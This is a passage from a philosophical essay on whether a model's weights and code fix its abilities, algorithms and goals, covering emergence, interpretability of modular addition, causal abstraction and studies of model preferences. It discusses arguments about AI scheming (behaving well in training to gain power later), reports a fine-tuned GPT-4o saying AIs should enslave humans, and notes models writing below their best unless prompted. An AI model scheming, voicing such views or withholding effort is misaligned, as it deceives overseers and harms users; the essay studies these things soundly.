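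This test is more useful than asking whether anyone was surprised, but it sometimes seems to require that someone has identified the simpler variables. It would be strange if an ability became emergent only when a researcher identified them. It is better to require only that the variables exist, and to treat finding them as the evidence that they do.

Even if language models passed the test, this wouldn't count against determination. We can describe water by its pressure and ignore its molecules, but the molecules still fix the pressure. Similarly, if researchers found that a few variables explained how a model adds, they would calculate the variables' values from the model's weights and activations, so two copies with the same weights and activations couldn't differ in those variables.

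### From model size to parameters

Someone might nevertheless use the research on emergent abilities to argue against determination:

1. Nobody could predict from the size of a model whether it would have a certain ability.
2. So the size of a model doesn't fix whether it has the ability.
3. So the parameters of a model don't fix whether it has the ability.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, because there might be a pattern that nobody has noticed. Zhao and colleagues give a better reason to accept the second step, since their models of the same size had different abilities.

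But the third step doesn't follow from the second. The size of a model is just the number of its parameters, and we can't infer their values from that number. Similarly, knowing that a panel has three switches isn't enough to determine whether most of them are on, although the states of the switches fix the answer. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, there are 2 to the power of 208 billion ways to set the parameters of a model with 13 billion of them. One of these ways is to set them all to zero, and we wouldn't expect the resulting model to be able to add.

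Refuting determinationism about capabilities would require two systems with the same parameters, code, harness, hardware and test conditions, but different chances of success. Different results over a few attempts wouldn't be enough, since they could be due to luck. Experiments on models of different sizes can't provide such a pair, because the models' parameters differ.

Researchers may still have to run a model to find out what it can do, but that would make its abilities at most weakly emergent. Strong emergence would require extra laws, and research on emergent abilities gives us no reason to believe in them. Thinking Machines' experiment is some evidence against such laws, at least for simple answers. Once the researchers removed the effect of batch size, the same parameters and prompt produced the same 1,000 tokens every time.

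## Whether a network's algorithm can be reduced to its weights

Even if a network's weights and code determine what it can do, they don't make it obvious how. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, and we can think of it as an attempt at reduction. When someone says that a network adds numbers, an interpretability researcher looks for the structure inside the network that this description refers to, much as physicists found out what "temperature" refers to in a gas.

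There may be more than one such structure, because different algorithms can give the same answers. To multiply 25 by 16, one person might use long multiplication, while another repeatedly doubles one number and halves the other (50 × 8, 100 × 4). The claim that a network adds is about its outputs, but the claim that it uses a particular algorithm is also about the steps that produce them.

### Adding on a clock face

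Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny relative of today's language models, to add whole numbers modulo 113. This means subtracting 113 from any total of 113 or more, as a clock does with 12. The network saw 30% of the possible pairs. At first it merely memorised them, but after about 10,000 passes through the data its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. By examining the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it was adding a and b:

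1. It represents each number n as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wn) and sin(wn). Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called a frequency.
2. It adds the two angles by means of trigonometric identities, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is correct.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

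On an ordinary clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same position as 60°, where 2 is, so 8 + 6 gives 2.

The network needs several frequencies because, with only one, some wrong answer always scores about 0.998, nearly as high as the right answer's score of 1. It used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5, and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

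Nanda and colleagues checked that the network relies on this structure. When they replaced its scores with a weighted sum of the cosines in step 3, its error on new pairs fell by about four-fifths. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, whereas removing all the others improved it slightly. They also found that the mechanism had been forming gradually before the sudden rise in accuracy.

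### A second algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this the Clock algorithm and found that similar networks can learn a different one. They trained transformers to add two numbers modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention mechanism, which normally controls how much the network draws on each part of its input, so that it treated both numbers alike. These networks learned the Pizza algorithm, which also puts the numbers on a circle but then finds the point halfway between them.

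On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 6 and 10 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. Since it doesn't matter which side of the centre the midpoint falls on, the network needs something like an absolute value, whereas the Clock algorithm needs multiplication.

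The two algorithms give different scores:

- **Clock:** cos(w(a + b − c))
- **Pizza:** |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre, which is on every line.

| Numbers on a 12-hour clock | Correct answer | Clock's score for it | Pizza's score for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
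| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% with three. With a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

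Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention continuously and found a fairly sharp transition from Pizza to Clock, with some possible hybrids in between. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, while others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves.

This seems to be a case of multiple realization. Researchers know every parameter of every network here, whereas philosophers who appealed to octopuses had to guess how an octopus's brain produces pain. The difference between multiplying and taking an absolute value seems to meet Polger and Shapiro's standard for genuine multiple realization, since it affects how the network gets its answer. A reductionist can still reduce addition locally, one network or one family of networks at a time, as Lewis and Kim proposed for pain.

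### Are they really different algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime modulus like 59 can't be factored into smaller divisors like these, but each frequency still favours some answers over others, and only the right answer is favoured by all of them. Assuming that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer from the others by a comfortable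 margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

They compare this to a method for searching a network of roads, which a programmer can write with different data structures. They accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly notes that many circuits can implement a given algorithm. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the two designs learn different algorithms. They studied whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that both designs represent the numbers in geometrically and topologically equivalent ways.

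Even if that is right, the networks Zhong and colleagues compared differed measurably. Only one gave correct answers much lower scores when the two numbers were far apart on a circle. Whether this makes the algorithms different depends on how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. Trigonometric methods do seem common, however. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network trained to add numbers shown as pictures also uses trigonometric identities.

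### Causal abstraction

To settle such disputes, we need a standard for when a network implements an algorithm. An early proposal was that a system implements a computation if we can map its states to the computation's states so that the transitions match. This turned out to be too easy to satisfy. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require in addition that the two respond to interventions in the same way:

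τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the lower-level system, H is the algorithm, and Lᵢ is L after an intervention i, such as holding a neuron at a fixed value. "Run" gives the resulting values of all the variables. The map τ translates values in L into values in H, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The equation has to hold for every intervention that ω translates, so intervening on L and then translating the resulting values must give the same result as translating the intervention and then applying it to H.

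Suppose the lower-level model L has three whole-number variables, x, h and y, with h = x + 1 and y = 3h. The higher-level model H has three variables, X, S and Y, each either odd or even. In H, S is the opposite of X, and Y is the same as S. Let τ replace each number with "odd" or "even".

1. If x = 4, then h = 5 and y = 15, which τ translates as even, odd, odd. H gives the same result when X is even.
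2. Now leave x at 4 but set h to 8. Then y = 24, which gives even, even, even. If we set S to "even" in H, Y is also even, so the two still match.
3. They always match, because 3h is odd if and only if h is odd.

A rival model in which Y is the opposite of X and S has no effect on Y matches L as long as nobody intervenes. But when we set h to 8, it wrongly predicts that Y will be odd.

A variable in the algorithm can correspond to several neurons. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, with negative results replaced by 0. Neither neuron's value alone is enough to determine whether x₁ and x₂ are equal, but both values are 0 if and only if x₁ = x₂.

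To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers often run the network on one input and replace some of its activations with those from another input. They make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and check whether it gives the same output as the network. The proportion of swaps for which the outputs match is called interchange intervention accuracy.

### Many explanations of one network

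Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these identify a unique explanation. They trained networks on logical functions, keeping the networks tiny so that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "A or B but not both". There are many ways to compute this, including "A or B, and not both A and B" and "A without B, or B without A".

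They searched this network for circuits (parts that reproduce its behaviour by themselves) and found 85 that worked perfectly. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also started from just two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

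Increasing the number of neurons in each hidden layer from two to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations but generally still left more than one.

Some of this ambiguity results from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two nodes, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is "A or B". Either node alone reproduces the output, so preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie. But if X is 1 and we set A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, while the circuit containing only A outputs 0. Interventions on single nodes therefore rule out both smaller circuits and show that the correct one contains A and B.

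It isn't clear how far the problem extends to real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable, which suggests that researchers could choose between them with further tests. In a test of small groups of neurons, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

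### Matching any network to any algorithm

A more fundamental problem is that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, if the maps are unrestricted, any network matches any algorithm for the same task under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is endless.
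- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to correspond to the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the activations always contain enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can use this information to compute the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, the map can translate the result back into activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The map itself therefore carries out the algorithm, just as a test harness could contain the solutions to the test.

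Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The language models they used had 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with at least 160 million learned the task. Yet with complicated maps, the same algorithm matched models of every size. It even perfectly matched untrained models, whose weights were random. The theorem doesn't cover models that can't do the task, so these experiments suggest that the problem is wider than the theorem shows.

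Our three-variable system illustrates the problem on a small scale. It adds 1 to x and then triples the result. But an algorithm that triples x and then adds 3 also matches it, if we map h to 3h − 3. For example, if we set h to 8, then y is 24. The map turns 8 into 21, and adding 3 gives 24 again. Saying that the system really adds 1 first assumes that h stands for the number it is equal to, and a neuron's activation doesn't come with an interpretation of this kind.

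### Restricting the maps

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it. This removes much of the triviality. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's own ability. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the restriction formally, and they cite evidence that networks represent some things nonlinearly. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps also mislead, by combining causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable a researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could seem to control whether its verb was singular or plural.

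Another response is to prefer simpler explanations. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it would be strange to reject a completely different explanation merely for using one more node. In their experiments, simplicity didn't single out one explanation. Simplicity doesn't help with the three-variable system either, because tripling and then adding 3 is hardly more complicated than adding 1 and then tripling.

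Geiger and colleagues accept that looser restrictions on maps may allow too many claims about what a network represents. They think the best way to explore which maps to allow is to consider generalisation and prediction. A test by Sutter and colleagues gives this some support. Their map failed on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in its training, which suggests that it had memorised details of the names. But their maps did generalise to other new examples, even for untrained networks, so the test has to use examples that differ from the training data in relevant ways. Even this doesn't always produce a unique answer, since h ↦ 3h − 3 works for every number.

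Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it helps us predict and control the network. They compare the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This view is reasonable for many practical purposes, but it means giving up the claim to have discovered *the* algorithm. If two algorithms match a network equally well, someone who insists that it uses one rather than the other is in a similar position to Ernie, who thinks that 3 is a member of 17.

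None of these results shows that a network's weights fail to determine its algorithm. Two networks with the same weights and code match the same algorithms under the same maps. A reductionist can therefore take "This network uses the Clock algorithm" to mean that the Clock algorithm matches the network under some map of an allowed kind. The weights and code determine whether this is true once we specify the allowed maps and the inputs, but we have to specify those ourselves. If we allow every map, the claim may be true only in an uninformative way, as when a property is defined by an arbitrary disjunction.

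### Decomposing the weights

Most of these methods study activations, which change with every input. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the motivation for another approach. If training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. The difficulty is that a network's weights form large grids of numbers (matrices), which we can divide up in many ways. For example:

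```
| 1  0 |   | 1  0 |   | 0  0 |
| 0  1 | = | 0  0 | + | 0  1 |

| 1  0 |   | 0.5  0.5 |   |  0.5  -0.5 |
| 0  1 | = | 0.5  0.5 | + | -0.5   0.5 |
```

Suppose every input is a pair of numbers, one of which is 0, such as (5, 0). If we divide the matrix as in the top line, only one part affects a given input. If we divide it as in the bottom line, we always need both parts, since (5, 0) becomes (2.5, 2.5) + (2.5, −2.5). The top line is therefore a better guide to how the matrix handles these inputs.

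Parameter decomposition methods search for such divisions throughout a network. The parts must add up to the original weights, each part should be simple, and as few as possible should matter for any one input. An early method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that requires less computation and applied it to slightly larger models.

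*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens into numbers and back. Its method has a stricter test for whether parts are unnecessary. The model's output should stay the same when we remove any combination of the supposedly unnecessary parts, wholly or partly. Removing them all together isn't a sufficient test, because the effects of two parts might cancel out. There are too many combinations to check, so the method searches for the ones that change the output most.

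The result was about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicted text using these parts. Lower loss means better predictions, and the last column shows what proportion of its training the original model had completed when it predicted equally well.

| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent training |
| --- | --- | --- |
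| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with some estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The decomposition therefore captures much of the model's behaviour, but it doesn't fully pass its own test. After a 20-step search for the most damaging removals, the model's predictions diverged from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure, and after 160 steps they diverged by about 25. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the decomposition is not robust to such long searches, but they don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable. As a more practical test, they used what they had learned about the parts to hand-edit how the model predicts words about emotions.

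The model is about 2,600 times smaller than the largest version of GPT-3, so it is not yet known whether the method works on models of that size. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that calling the parts a network's true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

Even a perfect decomposition would not complete the reduction. In the small language model, two of the parts together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Researchers can't tell this from the parts' numbers alone. They have to work it out from when the parts are active and what they affect, so they still need a standard for deciding which interpretations to accept.

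## Whether parameters fix an AI system's goals

We can't infer what an AI system is trying to do just from what it can do. For example, a model that can write a computer virus might never write one unless someone asks. Whether a system's parameters and code fix its goals depends on what it is to have a goal. Much of the argument about that question has come from people who disagree about how dangerous future systems will be.

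### The counting argument

An AI is scheming if it behaves well in training only so that it can gain power later and pursue goals of its own. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument for expecting this:

1. Many different goals would lead a capable model to scheme, because behaving well in training is a useful step towards almost any long-term goal.
2. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward in training.
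3. So, among the models that would get high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning gives a false result about arithmetic. Suppose a network is trained on 992 of the 100 million addition problems with two four-digit numbers. Each of the other problems has 19,999 possible answers, so almost every set of answers that is right on the 992 is wrong on most of the rest. Such networks do learn to add, although the counting argument implies that they should memorise their training problems and fail on new ones.

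Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which tells us to treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with an old puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle is 1/3 if we pick the line's two ends at random, but 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random. There is likewise no single correct way to list possible goals. The post still allows that counting arguments provide some evidence.

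Someone could try to save the argument by adopting the philosopher Michael Huemer's suggestion that the principle of indifference be applied only to whatever is explanatorily fundamental. If goals explain behaviour and not the reverse, we could count goals without having to count ways of answering addition problems. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental "goal realism". On an extreme version, a system has a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that pursues whatever goal is in it. Belrose and Pope prefer "goal reductionism", on which an AI learns many rules of thumb for different situations, and talk about its goals is just a way of classifying the resulting behaviour. Belrose later described the attack on goal realism as "an argument in the alternative", aimed at readers who still accept some form of indifference.

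Carlsmith replied that the number of possibilities can matter even if it sometimes misleads. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, it seems fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. That judgement shouldn't change much if we learn that he played golf last week, even though the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Evidence that he loves Mexican food would matter much more, as would evidence, in the case of AI, that training disfavours schemers in particular.

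Evan Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope count the wrong things. Suppose we pick a 20-bit program at random. If adding requires 8 particular bits, the other 12 can be anything, so 4,096 programs add. If listing the training answers requires 18 particular bits, only four programs do that. Counting programs therefore favours learning to add. This answers the comparison with arithmetic, but it doesn't show that schemers outnumber non-schemers, which depends on how many bits each kind requires. It is also unclear how closely training a network resembles picking a program at random.

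### Are reduced goals less dangerous?

Goal reductionism doesn't make scheming any less harmful, and we can't tell from it alone how likely scheming is. Hot steam burns people even if its temperature is nothing but the motion of its molecules. Similarly, if having the goal of gaining power is nothing but a pattern of behaviour, a system with that pattern will still try to gain power. A reductionist can describe scheming itself as a pattern, roughly behaving well while people can correct the system and taking control when they can't. Belrose and Pope later said they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

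If Huemer is right, goal reductionism rules out estimating the likelihood by counting goals, since goals wouldn't be fundamental. But behaviour isn't fundamental either, because the parameters and code explain it. Under Huemer's restriction, we would consider possible parameter settings, or the training that produces them. This approach is closer to Hubinger's argument than to the one Belrose and Pope attack.

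Carlsmith also suspects that goal reductionism leaves something out. Someone who wants to visit New York may book a flight because she has that goal in mind and sees how the flight would achieve it. He thinks an AI that reasoned about its goals this way would be goal-directed in a fairly robust sense, although he grants that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in a very thin sense. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the essay, another critic points out that people sometimes scheme and seem to have internal goals, so someone who thinks AIs won't scheme needs to identify a relevant difference between AIs and people. Reductionism isn't such a difference, because if it is true, it is presumably true of both.

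Belrose and Pope have a more specific argument against goal slots. Training a whole network for a task usually works better than building it from reusable modules, and a system that could pursue any goal would have to store a lot of information irrelevant to its present one. This is a good reason to doubt that training will produce a separate goal slot, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will produce what Carlsmith calls "messy" goal-directedness, in which the goal is not cleanly separable from the rest of the system.

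Even if goals reduce to something, it needn't be behaviour. Belrose and Pope argue that a system's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation, so goals supervene on behaviour. This suggests that behaviour is the lower level, but supervenience doesn't establish which level is more basic, as the example of a square's sides and area showed. Behaviour itself supervenes on the parameters, the code, the inputs and the other conditions in which the system runs, so a reductionist could just as well look for goals inside the network.

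### Representations and patterns

On one view, a system's goal is something it represents. *Risks from Learned Optimization* describes systems that search through possible plans for those that score highly on an internally represented objective. If the goal is the part of the network that stores this objective, this is an entity reduction.

Belrose and Pope doubt that we could learn a system's actual goal from such an objective. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many plans for an operation, uses a second network to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If it considers enough plans, it may choose one that exploits a flaw in the second network, such as cleaning the operating theatre for ever and never operating. The planner doesn't pursue fewer lawsuits in a flexible or creative way. This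 is a good objection to assuming that the objective's label describes the planner's goal, but we could still say that the planner's goal is a low estimate, which it achieves very well.

A system can also seem to have a goal that it doesn't represent anywhere. Dennett recalled a programmer who said of a rival's chess program that it thought it should get its queen out early. This usefully described how the program played, although nothing like it was written in the code. On Dennett's view, a system has a goal if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does what is rational given its beliefs and desires. Listing a good chess program's move in every position would take an enormous table, but we can predict a great deal about its play just by assuming that it is trying to win. Dennett's view is most naturally understood as a fact reduction. "The program wants to win" can state a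 fact about a pattern in the program's moves, just as a sentence about the average family states a fact about real families, even if no part of the program is its desire to win.

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, gives a more exact test for agency. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Similarly, a neural network may fail to adapt to a change after training, even though training under the new conditions would have made it behave differently. Its parameters determine whether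 it passes by itself, but not whether it passes together with its training.

David Chalmers's 2025 programme of "propositional interpretability" draws on both mechanisms and behaviour. Its goal is to work out which propositional attitudes an AI system has, such as believing that it is raining or wanting the door to be shut, and ideally to log them as they change. Finding a part of the network that is active whenever a text mentions doors wouldn't be enough, because wanting the door to be shut, believing that it is shut and fearing that it is shut all involve doors. To distinguish these attitudes, researchers would need an account of what makes an internal state a desire rather than a belief.

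### One policy, three goals

Inferring goals from behaviour raises a problem that more observation can't solve. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a planner. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π.

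Suppose a kitchen robot washes a cup if it is dirty and leaves it alone if it is clean. Here are three reward functions it might have:

| Situation and action | R | −R | Zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dirty cup, wash | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Dirty cup, leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean cup, wash | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean cup, leave | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Each of them fits the robot's behaviour if we choose a suitable planner:

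- A rational planner that always takes the action with the highest reward, together with R.
- An anti-rational planner that always takes the action with the lowest reward, together with −R.
- A planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy regardless, together with the zero reward.

The robot's behavior is consistent with wanting clean cups, with wanting the opposite and being very bad at getting it, and with wanting nothing. It is also consistent with any other reward function, because a planner that ignores rewards produces the same behavior whatever the reward function is. We already know what the robot does in every situation, so watching it for longer wouldn't help us decide between these explanations.

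Choosing the simpler pair does not reliably decide between (p, R) and (−p, −R), which give the same policy because the two minus signs cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. A program for (p, R) needs only a few more symbols to put a minus sign in front of both parts, so the two pairs are almost equally simple.

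None of the three pairs in the list is much more complex than the simplest compatible pair, because we can calculate the policy from any compatible pair by applying p to R, and then construct each of the three from the policy in a few steps. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which a chosen pair has a one-symbol name.) Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming to prove it, that any sensible account of human goals and biases would be much more complex than these three pairs. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

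They conclude that people who agree about one another's goals must share "normative assumptions" that those people didn't learn from observation. Davidson similarly thought that we interpret Ann partly by assuming that she makes sense.

A goal reductionist can reply that there aren't three goals here, because a robot that wants dirty cups and always fails to get them behaves exactly like one that wants clean cups. This is reasonable as long as the robot stays the same. But suppose an engineer repairs the planner so that it always picks the action with the highest reward. A robot with R will still wash dirty cups, while one with −R will leave them dirty. So the difference could matter a lot for AI systems, which people often modify.

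The result leaves open the possibility that parameters fix goals. A robot that stores R and looks for the highest number would have different parameters or code from one that stores −R and looks for the lowest, and both would differ from one that stores a list of actions. But we still need assumptions to interpret what we find inside. An engineer might call the numbers in the second robot "costs", and a robot that minimises costs is perfectly rational. As with the causal maps between networks and algorithms, the numbers alone don't determine how we should interpret them. We could decide that a number counts as a reward only if the system tends to choose actions that make it higher. Given a rule like this, the parameters and code can determine whether the robot wants clean cups, but they don't determine which rule to use.

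### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether language models have values. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options in case a model favoured one letter.

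They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the model's answers as well as possible. The predicted probability that the model prefers x to y is:

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average utility of 1 and each has a variance of ½, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

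Larger models fitted this formula better. They also had fewer cyclical preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. If a model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate utilities from the numbers models compute while running. They conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

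Consistency isn't enough to establish this. A program that always chose the option that comes first in the alphabet would never have cyclical preferences, but we wouldn't say that it valued that option more than the others. The open questions and the internal estimates are better evidence, because they suggest that the ranking isn't confined to one type of question.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated such rates by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a, then N₁ lives in one are worth N₂ in the other when:

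ln(N₁/N₂) = (b₂ − b₁)/a

Suppose b₂ − b₁ is 0.23. If a is 1, the exchange rate is about 1.3 to 1, but if a is 0.1, it is about 10 to 1. A small preference for one country can therefore produce a very unequal exchange rate if the number of lives at stake has little effect on the model's preferences. It isn't clear how much of GPT-4o's result this explains.

The method also forces a model to choose even if it is indifferent. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the main findings didn't replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. In a separate test, they gave five models 180 survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey, which was 0.114 on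 a scale from 0 to 1. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) likewise found that models' moral preferences were inconsistent across several versions of the same question.

A model's choice can depend on the wording, just as its score can depend on its harness. This instability is compatible with determination, because the parameters and code may still fix what the model would choose, or how often it would choose each option, under every wording. But instability counts against reducing a preference to a single internal ranking that the model uses for every choice.

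### Preferences without motivation

A goal should affect what a system does, not only what it says it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first estimated each model's preferences among religions, animals, countries and policies, using much the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting.

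They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for. If the models cared about these outcomes, they should have written better entries for the ones they had ranked high.

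| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
| --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Told to make a strong effort against not told | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is consistent with no effect. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The last row also suggests that the models didn't ignore the prize.

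Telling the models to try harder helped a lot, which suggests they hadn't already been doing their best. This counts against the objection that a professional translator would do equally good work for a charity she likes and for one she doesn't. A better objection is that a model may not treat the prize as real. The seven models also didn't include the strongest models of 2026, whose preferences might be more closely connected with their behaviour.

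The experiment makes it doubtful that the ranking is a goal in these models. Even if researchers identified the ranking with a pattern of activity in the network, they would have reduced a disposition to answer questions in a certain way, not yet a desire. On Lewis's approach, a desire is the state that plays a certain causal role, which includes making us try to get what we want. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that the ranking has this effect. Fact reduction is easier because "This model chooses x over y when it has to pick one" states a fact about the model's outputs, but that claim is much weaker than "This model wants x."

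### Misalignment from insecure code

Training can also change a model's character in ways nobody intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The resulting model sometimes also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, such as by saying that AIs should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

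In another version, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned. So the code the model learned to write doesn't by itself fix how it will behave elsewhere. This is consistent with the claim that the parameters fix its behavior, because the two models ended up with different parameters.

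Researchers soon looked for the cause inside the models. A network's activity at one point is a list of numbers, which we can treat as an arrow h in a space with many dimensions. If v is an arrow of length 1 in some direction, we can remove whatever part of h points in that direction:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

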